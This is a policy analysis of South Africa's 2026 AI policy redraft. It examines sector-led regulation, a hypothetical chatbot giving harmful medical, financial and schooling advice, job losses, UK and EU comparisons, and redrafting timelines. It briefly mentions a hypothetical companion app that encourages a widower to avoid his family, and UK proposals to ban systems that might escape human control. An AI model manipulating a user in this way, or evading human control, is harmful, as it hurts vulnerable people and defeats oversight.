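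The FSCA's reasoning about banks and insurers also applies to sectors following national guidelines, and more strongly, since most have less capacity than finance. This strengthens the case for making a few items compulsory in every sector, which would also give weaker sectors something to copy. Making them compulsory would require either a law or a binding rule in each sector, and the sectors least able to write a strategy would also be the slowest to write such a rule.

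## AI that falls between sectors

Even if every sector wrote a strong AI strategy, some uses of AI would belong to no sector and others to several. The April draft from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies called AI a "strategic general-purpose technology". One AI product can serve a clinic, a bank and a classroom, which is a reason to be careful about dividing the rules by sector.

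### Gaps and conflicting demands

Suppose a widower in Durban subscribes to an AI companion app and talks to it for hours every day. After a few months, its replies start encouraging him to avoid his family. The app is not a medical device, because its maker does not intend it to diagnose or treat anything. It sells no financial products and needs no licence from ICASA. No regulator licenses companion apps, and sector strategies are unlikely to mention them.

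He would still have some protection under general laws. The Information Regulator could examine what the company does with his messages. The National Consumer Commission could investigate the app under the Consumer Protection Act of 2008, which includes software in its definition of goods. But neither has specific rules on how an app should respond to a lonely person, and both would probably hear about the problem only after he had been harmed. The sector-led approach would not create this gap, but it risks leaving nobody responsible for noticing it.

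Lenders could instead face conflicting demands from different regulators. Suppose the financial regulators told banks to check whether their credit models disadvantage black applicants. The simplest check is to record each applicant's race and compare refusal rates. But POPIA treats race as special personal information, which organisations may process only under certain exceptions, so the Information Regulator might tell them to stop collecting it.

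One of those exceptions covers compliance with laws and other measures that protect people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. This exception would probably help the bank if the financial regulators had made the check a binding standard, but its position would be weaker if they had only recommended the check in a guideline. A cautious bank might then skip the check, and nobody would find out whether its model was biased. The regulators could settle this with a joint note, but the reported July design does not require them to write one.

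TechCabal warned in April that companies might learn to exploit the weak points in a system of many regulators. The maker of the companion app, for example, could avoid the health regulators by advertising it as "wellness" rather than therapy, even if many customers used it as a therapist.

### One chatbot, three kinds of advice

Suppose a mother in Polokwane uses a general-purpose chatbot made by an American company. On Monday she describes her young son's fever, and it recommends an adult dose of a painkiller. On Tuesday she asks what to do with R60,000 from an old pension, and it recommends a risky investment fund. On Wednesday it advises her 15-year-old daughter to swap mathematics for mathematical literacy, an easier subject that engineering and medical faculties do not normally accept.

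All three answers are bad, and all three came from the same model, but different bodies would have to deal with them.

| Advice | Who could act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The painkiller | The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority | Its powers depend on what the maker intends the software to do, and the maker says it is not for medical use |
| The investment fund | The FSCA, which licenses financial advisers | The company has no licence to withdraw and may have no office in South Africa |
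| The school subject | No education regulator | Umalusi checks examinations and the Council for Educators disciplines teachers, but neither has power over the company |
| All three | The Information Regulator and the National Consumer Commission | They can act on personal data and consumer rights, but they are not experts in medicine, investment or schooling |

The FSCA has the strongest claim. Under the Financial Advisory and Intermediary Services Act of 2002, anyone whose regular business includes recommending financial products needs a licence, whatever medium they use. The company would probably reply that it sells a general assistant and tells users to consult a professional, but a human adviser could not avoid the licence by giving the same warning.

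Whether the health products authority can act on the painkiller answer depends, oddly, on the chatbot's intended use. If a hospital had offered the same chatbot to patients as a symptom checker, its intended use would have been medical and the authority could have acted, even though the mother would have received the same advice and her son would have faced the same danger.

The daughter might not discover the mistake in the advice about mathematics until she applied to university, although that advice looks the least serious of the three. Her school could correct the mistake if she asked a teacher, but if she didn't, no regulator would have a reason to look into it.

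The general laws have limits too. POPIA applies to a foreign company only if it uses some means in South Africa to process the data, and a company with all its servers abroad might argue that it uses none. The Consumer Protection Act mostly covers transactions in which the consumer gives something in return, so it is harder to apply if the mother uses a free version.

A risk level for each sector would not fit this chatbot well. TechCabal pointed out that a chatbot can start as a low-risk tool and become a high-stakes one as it grows or takes in new data. Here the stakes changed between Monday and Wednesday because the mother asked different questions, even though the software stayed the same. If each sector rated the chatbot separately, it could have three ratings, and the company would not know which one applied until a user typed something.

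The mother would also have to work out where to complain. The ombudsperson proposed in the April draft would have given her one place to go. Without one, she might have to approach four bodies, each of which could reasonably say that most of her complaint was another body's responsibility.

### Developers outside every sector

Suppose a bank, a hospital group and a company that sells homework software build their products on the same foreign model. The model's developer releases an update that makes it more likely to agree with whatever a user suggests. The financial regulators can order the bank to fix its product, and the health regulators have some power over the hospitals. But none of them can order the developer to test its next update before release, because it is not a bank, a hospital or a school. The bank would probably find the fault first, and it would have no duty to warn the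 other two.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year studying the same problem. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concludes that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to spot the risks. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before their release, or to stop the release of a system that poses an unacceptable risk.

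A South African clinic would be in an even weaker position, because it would buy access on the developer's standard terms and could not realistically negotiate them. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand who chairs the panel advising on the redraft, raised the wider issue in November, when he joined President Ramaphosa's visit to Silicon Valley. He said that others were already deciding who owns the models and who sets the rules, according to SAnews' *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (2026). He thinks South Africa does not need to build everything itself but must be able to understand these systems and govern their use.

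AI agents make the division by sector harder to maintain. Rosman told the delegation that AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out substantial work with software tools. An agent that books a specialist, claims from a medical scheme and moves money to cover the shortfall works across two or three sectors in one task. If it pays the wrong person, the user may not know which step failed. TechCentral's *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026), an interview published on 4 December, covers, among other subjects, who is accountable when AI "goes rogue".

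South Africa has limited power over AI developers, which is one argument for leaving them alone, but its big buyers have some influence. If the large banks, the revenue service and the hospital groups all asked for the same test results before signing a contract, a developer would have a commercial reason to provide them. This would need no new law, although someone would have to organise it.

### Job losses

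AI could eliminate jobs in every sector at once, but a strategy for one sector would cover only the losses in that sector. A finance strategy might propose retraining bank clerks for jobs in insurance or telecoms call centres while those industries were automating the same jobs.

Rosman, who chairs the AI policy's advisory panel, expects AI to eliminate "ridiculous numbers of jobs" and says the policy can't yet fully address the problem (van Rooyen, 2026, *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*, 26 November). The phrase conveys an order of magnitude at best, which is too vague for any government to budget from. His admission about the policy is more informative, because the chair of an advisory panel would normally have strong reasons to promote the policy.

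In California he had listed widespread disruption to employment among the main risks of AI, and said that increasingly capable systems could do work that used to require years of education. He expected the next two to five years to be among the most consequential in the history of technology. Sector strategies that wait for the final policy are unlikely before 2027/28, so the two-year end of his range could fall within months of the first ones.

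Mlindi Mashologu of the DCDT told a conference that preserving jobs was one of the April draft's key objectives, and the draft called for AI to augment human labour rather than replace it, according to ITWeb's *South Africa’s draft AI policy puts ‘jobs first’ amid automation shift* (2026). But the DCDT has no power to make employers do this. The labour department is responsible for dismissal law, the National Treasury for tax incentives, and the higher education department for much of the training. A column in Business Report (2026) argued that the labour department should therefore be at the centre of AI policy, and complained that South Africa had no visible national plan for moving workers into new jobs.

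The law on dismissals also has a gap. The United Nations University's *Balancing job security and collective rights* explains that sections 189 and 189A of the Labour Relations Act of 1995 govern retrenchments, including those that new technology causes. Employers must consult before they retrench, but Mazodze (2026) pointed out in *How AI could quietly hollow out South Africa’s job market* that they have no such duty when they leave a post empty after someone resigns or retires.

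Suppose an insurer has 400 call-centre workers, of whom 60 leave each year. If it used AI to do their work instead of replacing them, it would have 220 workers after three years without having consulted anyone. The people who lose out are mostly young job-seekers who would have applied for the 180 posts that were not refilled. They have no employer to negotiate with and would be hard to identify.

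The section on jobs in the Democratic Alliance's *Regulating and Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Under a DA Government* (2026) is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Optimists point to forecasts that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, and the paper cites a World Economic Forum estimate of 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created. That estimate dates from 2018 and looked ahead only to 2022. The paper also describes GPT-4, a 2023 model, as the most powerful chatbot ever developed.

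The United Nations University cites a newer estimate from the same organisation, of 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created. These are global figures that also reflect changes such as the circular economy, and they do not show how many of the new jobs would be in South Africa. The university's article treats the losses as inevitable and the new jobs as less certain.

The National Economic Development and Labour Council (NEDLAC), where government negotiates with business, unions and community groups, is a more natural place for this problem than any single sector. *Labour Gets a Formal Seat on AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that NEDLAC took up AI as a summit theme in September, which gave unions a formal seat in the discussion. Ramokgopa, a Cabinet minister, said that social dialogue would be particularly important for protecting workers and wanted businesses to support their workers through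 the change (SAnews, *AI and new digital technologies must not leave SA's workforce behind*). But unions mostly represent people who already have jobs, so NEDLAC may pay more attention to retrenchments than to posts that companies never fill.

The government could go further and steer companies to adopt AI in ways that assist workers and protect jobs, as *South Africa's AI strategy must be pro-employment* (Naidoo, 2026) proposed. It could, for example, give tax relief to companies that retrain staff, or favour them when awarding public contracts. A new AI regulator would be of little use here, because a company breaks no rule by deciding not to replace a clerk who leaves.

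### Coordination and the British experience

The cheapest remedy for gaps and overlaps is a forum where regulators share information and agree on who does what, which would take little more than staff time. Parliament's communications committee chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, favours something like this because she thinks existing institutions only need better coordination. The financial regulators and the Information Regulator could use the forum to settle their disagreement over recording race. But it can't force a reluctant member to act, and it can't give anyone power over the advice about mathematics.

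*South Africa to finalize national AI policy by 2027* reported that the DCDT was already planning a quarterly forum on the digital economy, with five workstreams. That forum was for stakeholders, however, and consulting with companies does not replace agreement among regulators.

The United Kingdom has tried the approach most similar to South Africa's July design. In March 2023 the British government proposed that existing regulators apply five common principles to AI in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to challenge a decision. It did not create an AI regulator or put the principles into law. A team in central government would look for gaps, and ministers kept open the option of later requiring regulators to take the principles into account.

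In February 2024 the UK government asked the main regulators to publish their approaches to AI by the end of April. They all did, though the approaches varied in ambition. The Financial Conduct Authority explained how its existing rules matched each principle, and the medicines regulator described its plans for AI in medical devices. The Information Commissioner argued that data protection law already contained much of what the principles required. Ofsted, which inspects schools, said it would not directly inspect the quality of AI tools.

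South Africa could learn from how quickly British regulators produced their documents. They took about three months because the government had named them and set a deadline. They had also been working on AI for years, as few South African regulators outside finance have. Even so, education received the least detailed oversight, and South Africa's schools would probably have the same problem.

The British regulators for data protection, competition, communications and finance also run a joint forum. In 2024 they opened a pilot service that let a company put a question to all four and receive one answer. A similar service would help a South African bank with the race data, but not the mother in Polokwane, because the British forum has no member for health or schools.

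In May 2024, a House of Commons committee said the £10 million the UK government had set aside for regulators' AI skills was not enough. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was much more critical in September 2026. It called the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some AI harms and no single body coordinating them. It said people could be harmed and have no means of redress. Its examples included AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities.

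The committee made 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). It wanted an AI bill, a single independent regulator, advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and bans on the most dangerous uses. The bans would also cover very powerful systems that might escape human control, a risk that a financial or medical regulator could not manage alone.

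The British government has not agreed to a dedicated bill. It promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but more than two years later no AI bill had appeared. In September 2026 a spokesperson said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). But the government's formal reply to the committee, on 20 November, stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.

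Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He has set no timetable for a bill. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records the principle he put forward, that humans must always keep control of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, so even a country that relies on its regulators has decided it needs more central direction.

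This doesn't prove that a sector-led approach leads to more harm than one law would. The committee's job was to look for threats to human rights, and it did not compare Britain with a similar country that had a horizontal law. But Britain's regulators have more money and staff than most of South Africa's, and they still had serious gaps more than three years after the plan began. South Africa has little reason to expect coordination alone to work better.

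### An AI Act and the European Union

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on sector authorities, although it is often presented as the alternative to a sector-led approach. The Act sets the same duties across all 27 member states and divides AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. Each country chooses the authorities that enforce these rules. Financial supervisors normally enforce them for banks, and the authorities that already check medical devices enforce them for the AI inside those devices.

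The Act differs most from South Africa's plan in how it treats developers. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and give useful information to the companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission supervises these developers through its AI Office, so even those that belong to no sector have a regulator.

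The duties start at different times:

- **Bans on certain uses:** since 2 February 2025.
- **Duties for general-purpose models:** since 2 August 2025, with the Commission's power to impose fines a year later.
- **Duties for high-risk uses:** originally 2 August 2026 for most, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties would start no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for products, so the original dates may no longer apply.

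A law modelled on the EU's AI Act would fill the largest gap in the case of the Polokwane chatbot, because somebody would be able to question the developer. It would do less about the chatbot's individual answers. The Act treats some uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems that decide on admissions or mark students' work, but a parent asking a general chatbot about school subjects is a different kind of use.

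South Africa would also have less bargaining power than the EU, which has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries. Few developers would want to leave that market, but a developer facing a demanding South African law might withdraw its product or delay new versions. If the EU, with its large staff and long experience of product regulation, had trouble meeting its own timetable, South Africa should expect delays as well. Alex Sobel, who chairs the British committee, said that no country yet had an approach to AI regulation that was fit for purpose.

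The Democratic Alliance makes the clearest case for legislation. It says South Africa urgently needs laws against biased algorithms and other abuses, and wants a risk-based approach like the EU's. It would use guidelines and sandboxes as protection until the laws are ready. Members of Parliament have also discussed a proposal for an AI Act. The main drawbacks of legislation are that it takes time and that lasting definitions are hard to write.

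The British committee's sensible answer to the second of these was to put broad principles in the Act and the details in codes of practice, which are easier to update. That would also partly answer Sangoni-Diko's objection that AI develops faster than Parliament can legislate.

### A minimum standard

A shorter law could set only minimum requirements for every sector, and sectors could add stricter rules. The law might require organisations to tell people when AI has influenced an important decision about them, let them reach a person with the authority to change it, test the system before use, and name someone responsible for it. The British committee would probably want the requirement for human review worded carefully, since it found that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement.

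This idea has some support in South Africa, though for different reasons. Cabinet asked in June for national standards on the ethical use of AI, and the FSCA wants a short list of compulsory items for financial firms. The Democratic Alliance wants AI-generated content to be labelled, and government chatbots to identify themselves as automated and offer a human alternative. These demands overlap enough to make minimum requirements easier to pass than a full AI Act.

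A minimum could burden small organisations. A rural clinic might struggle to test a system properly, so the law would have to let it rely on tests by the supplier or a larger hospital. Sectors might also treat the minimum as all they had to do.

Each sector could try to adopt the minimum through its own rules, without an Act. But those rules would not cover developers or companion apps that belong to no sector. These are the cases where a minimum would help most.

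### A central authority

Kenya and Nigeria are moving towards centralised oversight, according to TechCabal. Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill follows the EU in focusing on high-risk systems, especially in surveillance, finance and public administration. Kenya's 2026 bill also sorts AI by risk but, with elections approaching, focuses particularly on fake images and video. It would let start-ups test products in sandboxes under lighter rules.

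Both were still bills when TechCabal described them in April 2026, so neither could show how a central authority works in practice. But they do show that a government with limited public money doesn't have to choose the sector-led approach.

Unlike sector regulators, a central authority could take the mother's whole complaint, question the developer, and investigate the companion app that no one else covers. It could also gather scarce experts in one place instead of having a dozen regulators compete for them. With the right powers, it could require a department to produce its overdue strategy.

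The main objections to a new authority are that it would need an Act and a budget, and that its staff would have to learn about mines, banks and hospitals at the same time. Existing regulators might also leave difficult AI cases to it, even when they understood those cases better.

The Democratic Alliance wants to give the job to a Cyber Commissioner, a post it first proposed in a 2023 bill to amend the Constitution. Such an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly, so this is probably the slowest option. The party designed the post for cybersecurity and acknowledges that the commissioner's mandate might need to change to cover AI. Expertise in cyber forensics would not help much in judging whether a pension recommendation was suitable. The party also admits that South Africa might lack the skills for the commissioner's work, and says the government must train officials.

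Stafford Masie has proposed a single AI office under the minister. It would be simpler to set up, but if it had no powers of its own, it would have the same weakness as a forum. If the redraft drops the April draft's new bodies, existing regulators will have to cover the gaps those bodies might have filled.

A smaller authority could be enough. Parliament could give it the power to decide which regulator leads when several are involved, set deadlines for their replies, take cases nobody else covers, and demand information from developers. The financial and health regulators would keep their own work. The authority would cost far less than seven new bodies but would still need an Act.

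The Information Regulator is one body that could oversee AI that falls between sectors, since it already works across every sector and can investigate complaints. The Democratic Alliance objects that AI extends far beyond personal information and needs a suitably qualified body. That is a fair criticism of the regulator's present mandate and expertise, but Parliament could widen the mandate with an ordinary Act and fund specialists. This would be quicker than amending the Constitution to create a commissioner, who would need the same specialists.

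## Who is writing the new policy, and by when

Officials at the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) are redrafting the policy, with advice from seven outside experts. The officials must propose what to do about AI that falls between sectors, and Cabinet can accept or change their proposal. The department has missed the first dates it gave Parliament, and a final policy is unlikely before August 2027.

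### The advisory panel

Malatsi personally contacted the seven people he wanted on the panel, according to MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026). The chair, Benjamin Rosman, called them "a hand-chosen group of people". The CSIR, the state research council that employs one of them, dates the appointment from 1 May. That was five days after Malatsi withdrew the April draft, which left little time for public nominations.

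| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Professor of computer science at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits); heads its MIND Institute for AI research |
| Vukosi Marivate | Professor at the University of Pretoria; directs its institute for data science and AI |
| Alison Gillwald | Digital policy researcher at Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town |
| Heather Irvine | Competition lawyer; co-heads the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans |
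| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission |
| Jabu Mtsweni | Head of information and cyber security at the CSIR |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate specialising in data privacy and cyber law |

Gillwald's appointment brings in a critic of the department, since Research ICT Africa had criticised the 2024 framework. But none of the seven panel members comes from a health, education, agriculture or financial body, which is a weakness if sectors are going to write the detailed strategies. The panel can judge whether a guideline makes sense for AI in general, but it may not know whether a rural clinic could follow it. The DCDT told MPs that it would consult other stakeholders separately before the redraft went out for comment, so it could still get advice from these sectors.

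The members are unpaid, and the department covers only logistics and support, Moonstone reported. Members had to declare conflicts of interest. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, a South African AI company in which Rosman has also been involved, and Rosman's institute received R17.5 million in research grants from Google in 2025. Tax breaks for start-ups or new duties for foreign developers could therefore affect organisations linked to panel members. Such ties are hard to avoid in a country with few AI specialists, and a panel without them would probably know less about AI.

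### What the panel does and what the officials do

The panel can't decide anything. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*, listed its five tasks:

- assess the withdrawn draft's positions and evidence, and compare them with good practice abroad
- say which parts to revise, expand or remove, and why
- recommend real, published sources to replace the invented ones
- answer specific questions from the minister in writing
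- read the new draft at the end and give a final opinion on it.

Jeanette Morwane, the department's acting deputy director-general, told MPs in May that Malatsi would take the panel's recommendations and that a team of officials would then redraft the policy. Rosman told MyBroadband that under the panel's terms of reference the government does not have to follow its advice, and that the panel did not know all the political constraints. In early June he was still unsure how much influence the advice would have.

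This is a normal way to divide the work, because officials, unlike professors, answer to a minister, but it is a little uncomfortable here. When MPs asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy on such a fast-moving subject, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't." He hopes the officials will learn from the experts as they go. Until then, the officials are writing the policy with advice from people who know more about AI but have other jobs.

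The final opinion is the panel's best protection against being ignored. It is supposed to cover whether the new draft accurately reflects the panel's recommendations and whether serious concerns remain. If Malatsi published it with the redraft, the public could see where the department had not followed the panel's advice. The terms he announced do not commit him to publishing it, and South Africa's access-to-information law lets public bodies refuse to release advice they obtained while making a policy.

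The panel may have had little say over the sector-led design. Its mandate refers to a framing document in which the DCDT sets out the government's priorities and the policy direction for the review. The department had scheduled the panel's review for July and August, but the first report of the new design appeared on 29 July. The panel may have recommended the design early, or the department may have settled it beforehand and asked the seven experts only how to carry it out.

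### Checking the references

Malatsi told MPs that the panel would help the department review and authenticate the references, but the mandate does not describe a method. Looking up each title would catch any false articles, but checking that a real article supports the proposal it is cited for takes longer. The redraft needs footnotes to its main proposals, which the April draft lacked. Without them, readers will be unable to check whether the sources support the proposals, even if every entry in the reference list is genuine.

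Replacing invented sources is risky because officials who keep a proposal and then look for research to support it will probably find some, even if the proposal is bad. The panel can avoid this by using its other power, which is to recommend that the department remove a proposal. Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel* reports that Rosman shares Malatsi's view that the new draft should rest on the best available evidence.

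Officials could also add new references while drafting, after the panel has finished its main review. A false reference would surely count as a serious concern in the final opinion, but only if somebody looked it up. Cabinet and its clusters did not look up the references last time.

### Dates promised and missed

The department gave Parliament a plan on 26 May. The panel would review the withdrawn draft in July and August, officials would write the new one in August and September, and Cabinet would deal with it in November and December. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reported the January 2027 target for public comment. Most of these dates have since changed.

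| Milestone | Date given in May 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials finish drafting | September 2026 | Working deadline of 30 November; no announcement that they met it |
| Redraft goes to Cabinet | November 2026 | By March 2027 |
| Public comment opens | January 2027 | After Cabinet approves the redraft for comment |
| Final policy | By the end of March 2027 | No new date |

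The May plan was never very realistic. If the department had published the redraft on 1 January, a 60-day comment period would have ended on 2 March. Officials would have had about four weeks to read the comments, revise the text and take it back through the clusters to Cabinet. Publication at the end of January would have left them no time.

March 2027 was originally the target for a final policy, but is now the target for getting a new draft to Cabinet. In May, Malatsi aimed to "finalise and deliver a credible AI policy outcome" by the end of the financial year, The Citizen reported. By September, he was committed only to putting a new draft before Cabinet by then, according to Schutters, which was four months later than previously planned. In late November, ITWeb was still reporting the department's target of a final policy in 2026/27, although the new timetable had already made that unattainable.

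Even the March date is uncertain. Van Rooyen reported in October that the redraft was due to reach Cabinet by March. Two days later, Whitehead reported that Cabinet was not due to approve it for public comment before March. Both can be right if officials submit the redraft and Cabinet approves it in March. If Cabinet sends it back for changes, public comment will start later.

The 30 November deadline was for the team working on the redraft. Rosman discussed the redraft in an interview on TechCentral's *TCS* (2026), published four days later, but the DCDT does not appear to have announced that the text was finished. Missing an internal deadline by a few weeks would not necessarily delay Cabinet, but the panel still has to give its final opinion and the draft may have to go through the clusters again, so there is little spare time before March.

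### An estimate of the final date

The April draft's timeline is a rough guide to the next steps. Cabinet approved the draft at its meeting of 25 March 2026, and it appeared in the Government Gazette 16 days later, according to the dates in SAnews. The public then had about 60 days to comment. The estimate below applies the same intervals to the redraft and allows three months for everything after the comments close.

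| Step (estimated) | If Cabinet approves it on 1 March 2027 | If Cabinet approves it on 31 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Redraft appears in the Gazette | 17 March | 16 April |
| Comment period ends | 16 May | 15 June |
| Cabinet adopts the final policy | Mid-August | Mid-September |

The earliest plausible date for a final policy is therefore mid-August 2027. This is an estimate, not a date the government has given, and its least certain part is the assumption that the work after the comments close will take three months. The department's February 2026 schedule allowed up to nine months for that work, which would put the final policy in February or March 2028.

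It could take even longer. Cabinet approved the April draft almost 18 months after the 2024 consultation ended, and the DCDT had only 32 submissions to read. That draft was much longer than the new one will be, so the comparison is a little unfair, but far more people will probably comment on the redraft after the scandal over the first version.

The April draft scheduled sector strategies for the financial year after the policy was finished. The same gap would now put strategies that wait for the national guidelines in 2028/29, assuming the policy and the guidelines are both on time. The government could shorten the wait by naming the responsible bodies and giving them a deadline, as Britain did. A minister who already knows what their sector needs could also start now and adjust the strategy later.

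### Parliament asks for a briefing

In November, shortly before the deadline on the 30th, officials working on the redraft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on their work, TechCentral reported. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) gives the same account.

Officials have a reasonable argument for not discussing an unfinished text that their minister and Cabinet have not approved, because MPs might criticise a proposal that the department was about to drop. But in February 2026 officials had briefed the same committee on the April draft before it reached Cabinet, including its timetable and its approach to regulators. They could have done at least that much again without handing over the text. They could also have told the committee whether the panel had finished its review and whether the department still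 expected to meet its dates.

The refusal conflicts with the committee's request in May, when the Parliament of South Africa announced that the department would have to explain how it would develop "a credible and consultative AI policy framework". MPs had already found that month's presentation too brief. By November, they had less information about the new draft than they'd had about the old one at the same stage.

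The Constitution requires ministers to give Parliament full and regular reports on matters under their control, and it lets committees summon anyone to give evidence or produce documents. The committee could call Malatsi himself, who cannot say that he lacks a mandate to speak for his own department. But it cannot make Cabinet adopt a particular policy.

Legislation would give MPs more control. At the November meeting, the committee was also weighing a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. A committee of the National Assembly can introduce a bill without waiting for the minister. The Presidency's rule that a policy should come before a bill applies to departments, so it would not stop MPs from legislating before the policy is finished. Any part of the policy that conflicted with the resulting Act would have no effect.

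The proposal before the committee is still far from becoming an Act. The committee would need to draft a bill, invite comments and win majorities in both houses. It could not introduce a bill that imposed a levy on AI companies, because the Constitution reserves money bills for the finance minister. The committee's chairperson, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, has argued for better coordination of existing institutions, although she also told the July symposium that governance should be seen as a strategic advantage rather than a constraint on innovation, as Mzekandaba reported.

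The proposal affects the redraft even if no bill follows. Officials who expect an Act can leave the binding rules to Parliament and keep the policy general, but if they expect none, they have to explain how guidelines will protect people in sectors that do nothing. MPs and officials would both make better choices if they knew each other's plans, and they missed an opportunity to find out at the November meeting.

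### The president's 90-day action plan

President Cyril Ramaphosa has meanwhile ordered a separate document. At the end of a visit to Silicon Valley in November, he told his delegation of about 300 people that the government must develop a "concrete national AI action plan" within 90 days. *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days* (Whitehead, 2026) described this as the trip's main concrete commitment.

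Mzekandaba (2026), in *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*, reported four priorities:

1. **Public services.** The government should find uses of AI that it can introduce quickly in education, healthcare, agriculture and public administration.
2. **Investment in infrastructure.** South Africa should use its renewable energy to attract data centres and eventually export computing services.
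3. **Local capability.** The country should build its own AI skills and systems, and give more people access to advanced technology.
4. **Risks and disruption.** The plan should cover cyber security, critical infrastructure, regulatory safeguards and retraining for workers.

The balance of priorities differs from the April draft's. Three of the four concern using or building AI, as investors such as Stafford Masie had wanted, and the fourth covers safeguards and retraining. This may partly reflect whom the president listened to. The plan will draw on meetings with technology companies and on ideas from South African researchers and business people, including a ten-point plan from Andile Ngcaba, chair of the investment firm Convergence Partners.

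A small team led by the Presidency will write the plan, with members from the relevant departments and agencies, business and academia. Ramaphosa said the team "must not become a structure that produces reports without results" and wanted it to have measurable targets, firm deadlines and the authority to coordinate action across government. The DCDT is not leading the team, although its officials will presumably have to contribute while they finish the redraft.

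The plan is due around 20 February 2027, before the redraft is scheduled to go to Cabinet in March. Ramaphosa intends to present the plan's main elements in his State of the Nation Address in February. Presidents usually give this speech in the first half of the month, so he may announce parts of the plan before the team has finished it.

This order of events could cause problems. Suppose the plan promises AI diagnosis in 50 public hospitals by the end of 2027. The health department would start buying systems several months before the final national policy, and perhaps a year or more before a health strategy set out who must check the results. Existing laws on medical devices and personal data would still apply to the hospitals. But contracts signed in the meantime would be expensive to change, and the strategy might be written to fit whatever the hospitals had bought.

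The team could require each project to name an accountable official and test the system before use, and the redraft could then draw on lessons from those projects. Ramaphosa's plan might also deal with job losses. Van Rooyen reported that, according to Rosman, the policy can't yet fully address them. Retraining needs money from several departments, and the Presidency is better placed than the DCDT to get them to agree.

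Mzekandaba noted that it is unclear how the plan fits with the AI policy, and comments by Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, made it less clear. SAnews' *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026) reported on 19 November, 11 days before the department's deadline for redrafting a policy, that the government was still discussing whether it needed guidelines or a policy framework for AI. Ntshavheni speaks for Cabinet, so her remarks are a good reason not to treat the July design as settled.

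She also said that compliance with guidelines would not be optional. Legally, it is optional until the guidelines become binding rules. She may have meant that the government would expect departments to follow the guidelines, or that binding rules would come later.

So far, central government has the main role in the action plan. The Presidency leads the team that coordinates the departments. Ntshavheni said the results of the trip would feed into the work of a committee of ministers on digital transformation, which already has its own roadmap. Education, healthcare and agriculture appear as sectors in which to use AI quickly, but Ramaphosa did not ask them to write their own strategies. The plan may assign them more work, since he wants it to set clear responsibilities.

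The Presidency's team could take over some of the coordination that the April draft gave to a National AI Commission, and this would not require an Act or a new institution. The team would also have more influence over ministers than the DCDT does, because the president appoints and can dismiss them. If the health department were a year late with its AI strategy, for example, the Presidency would probably get a faster response than Malatsi would.
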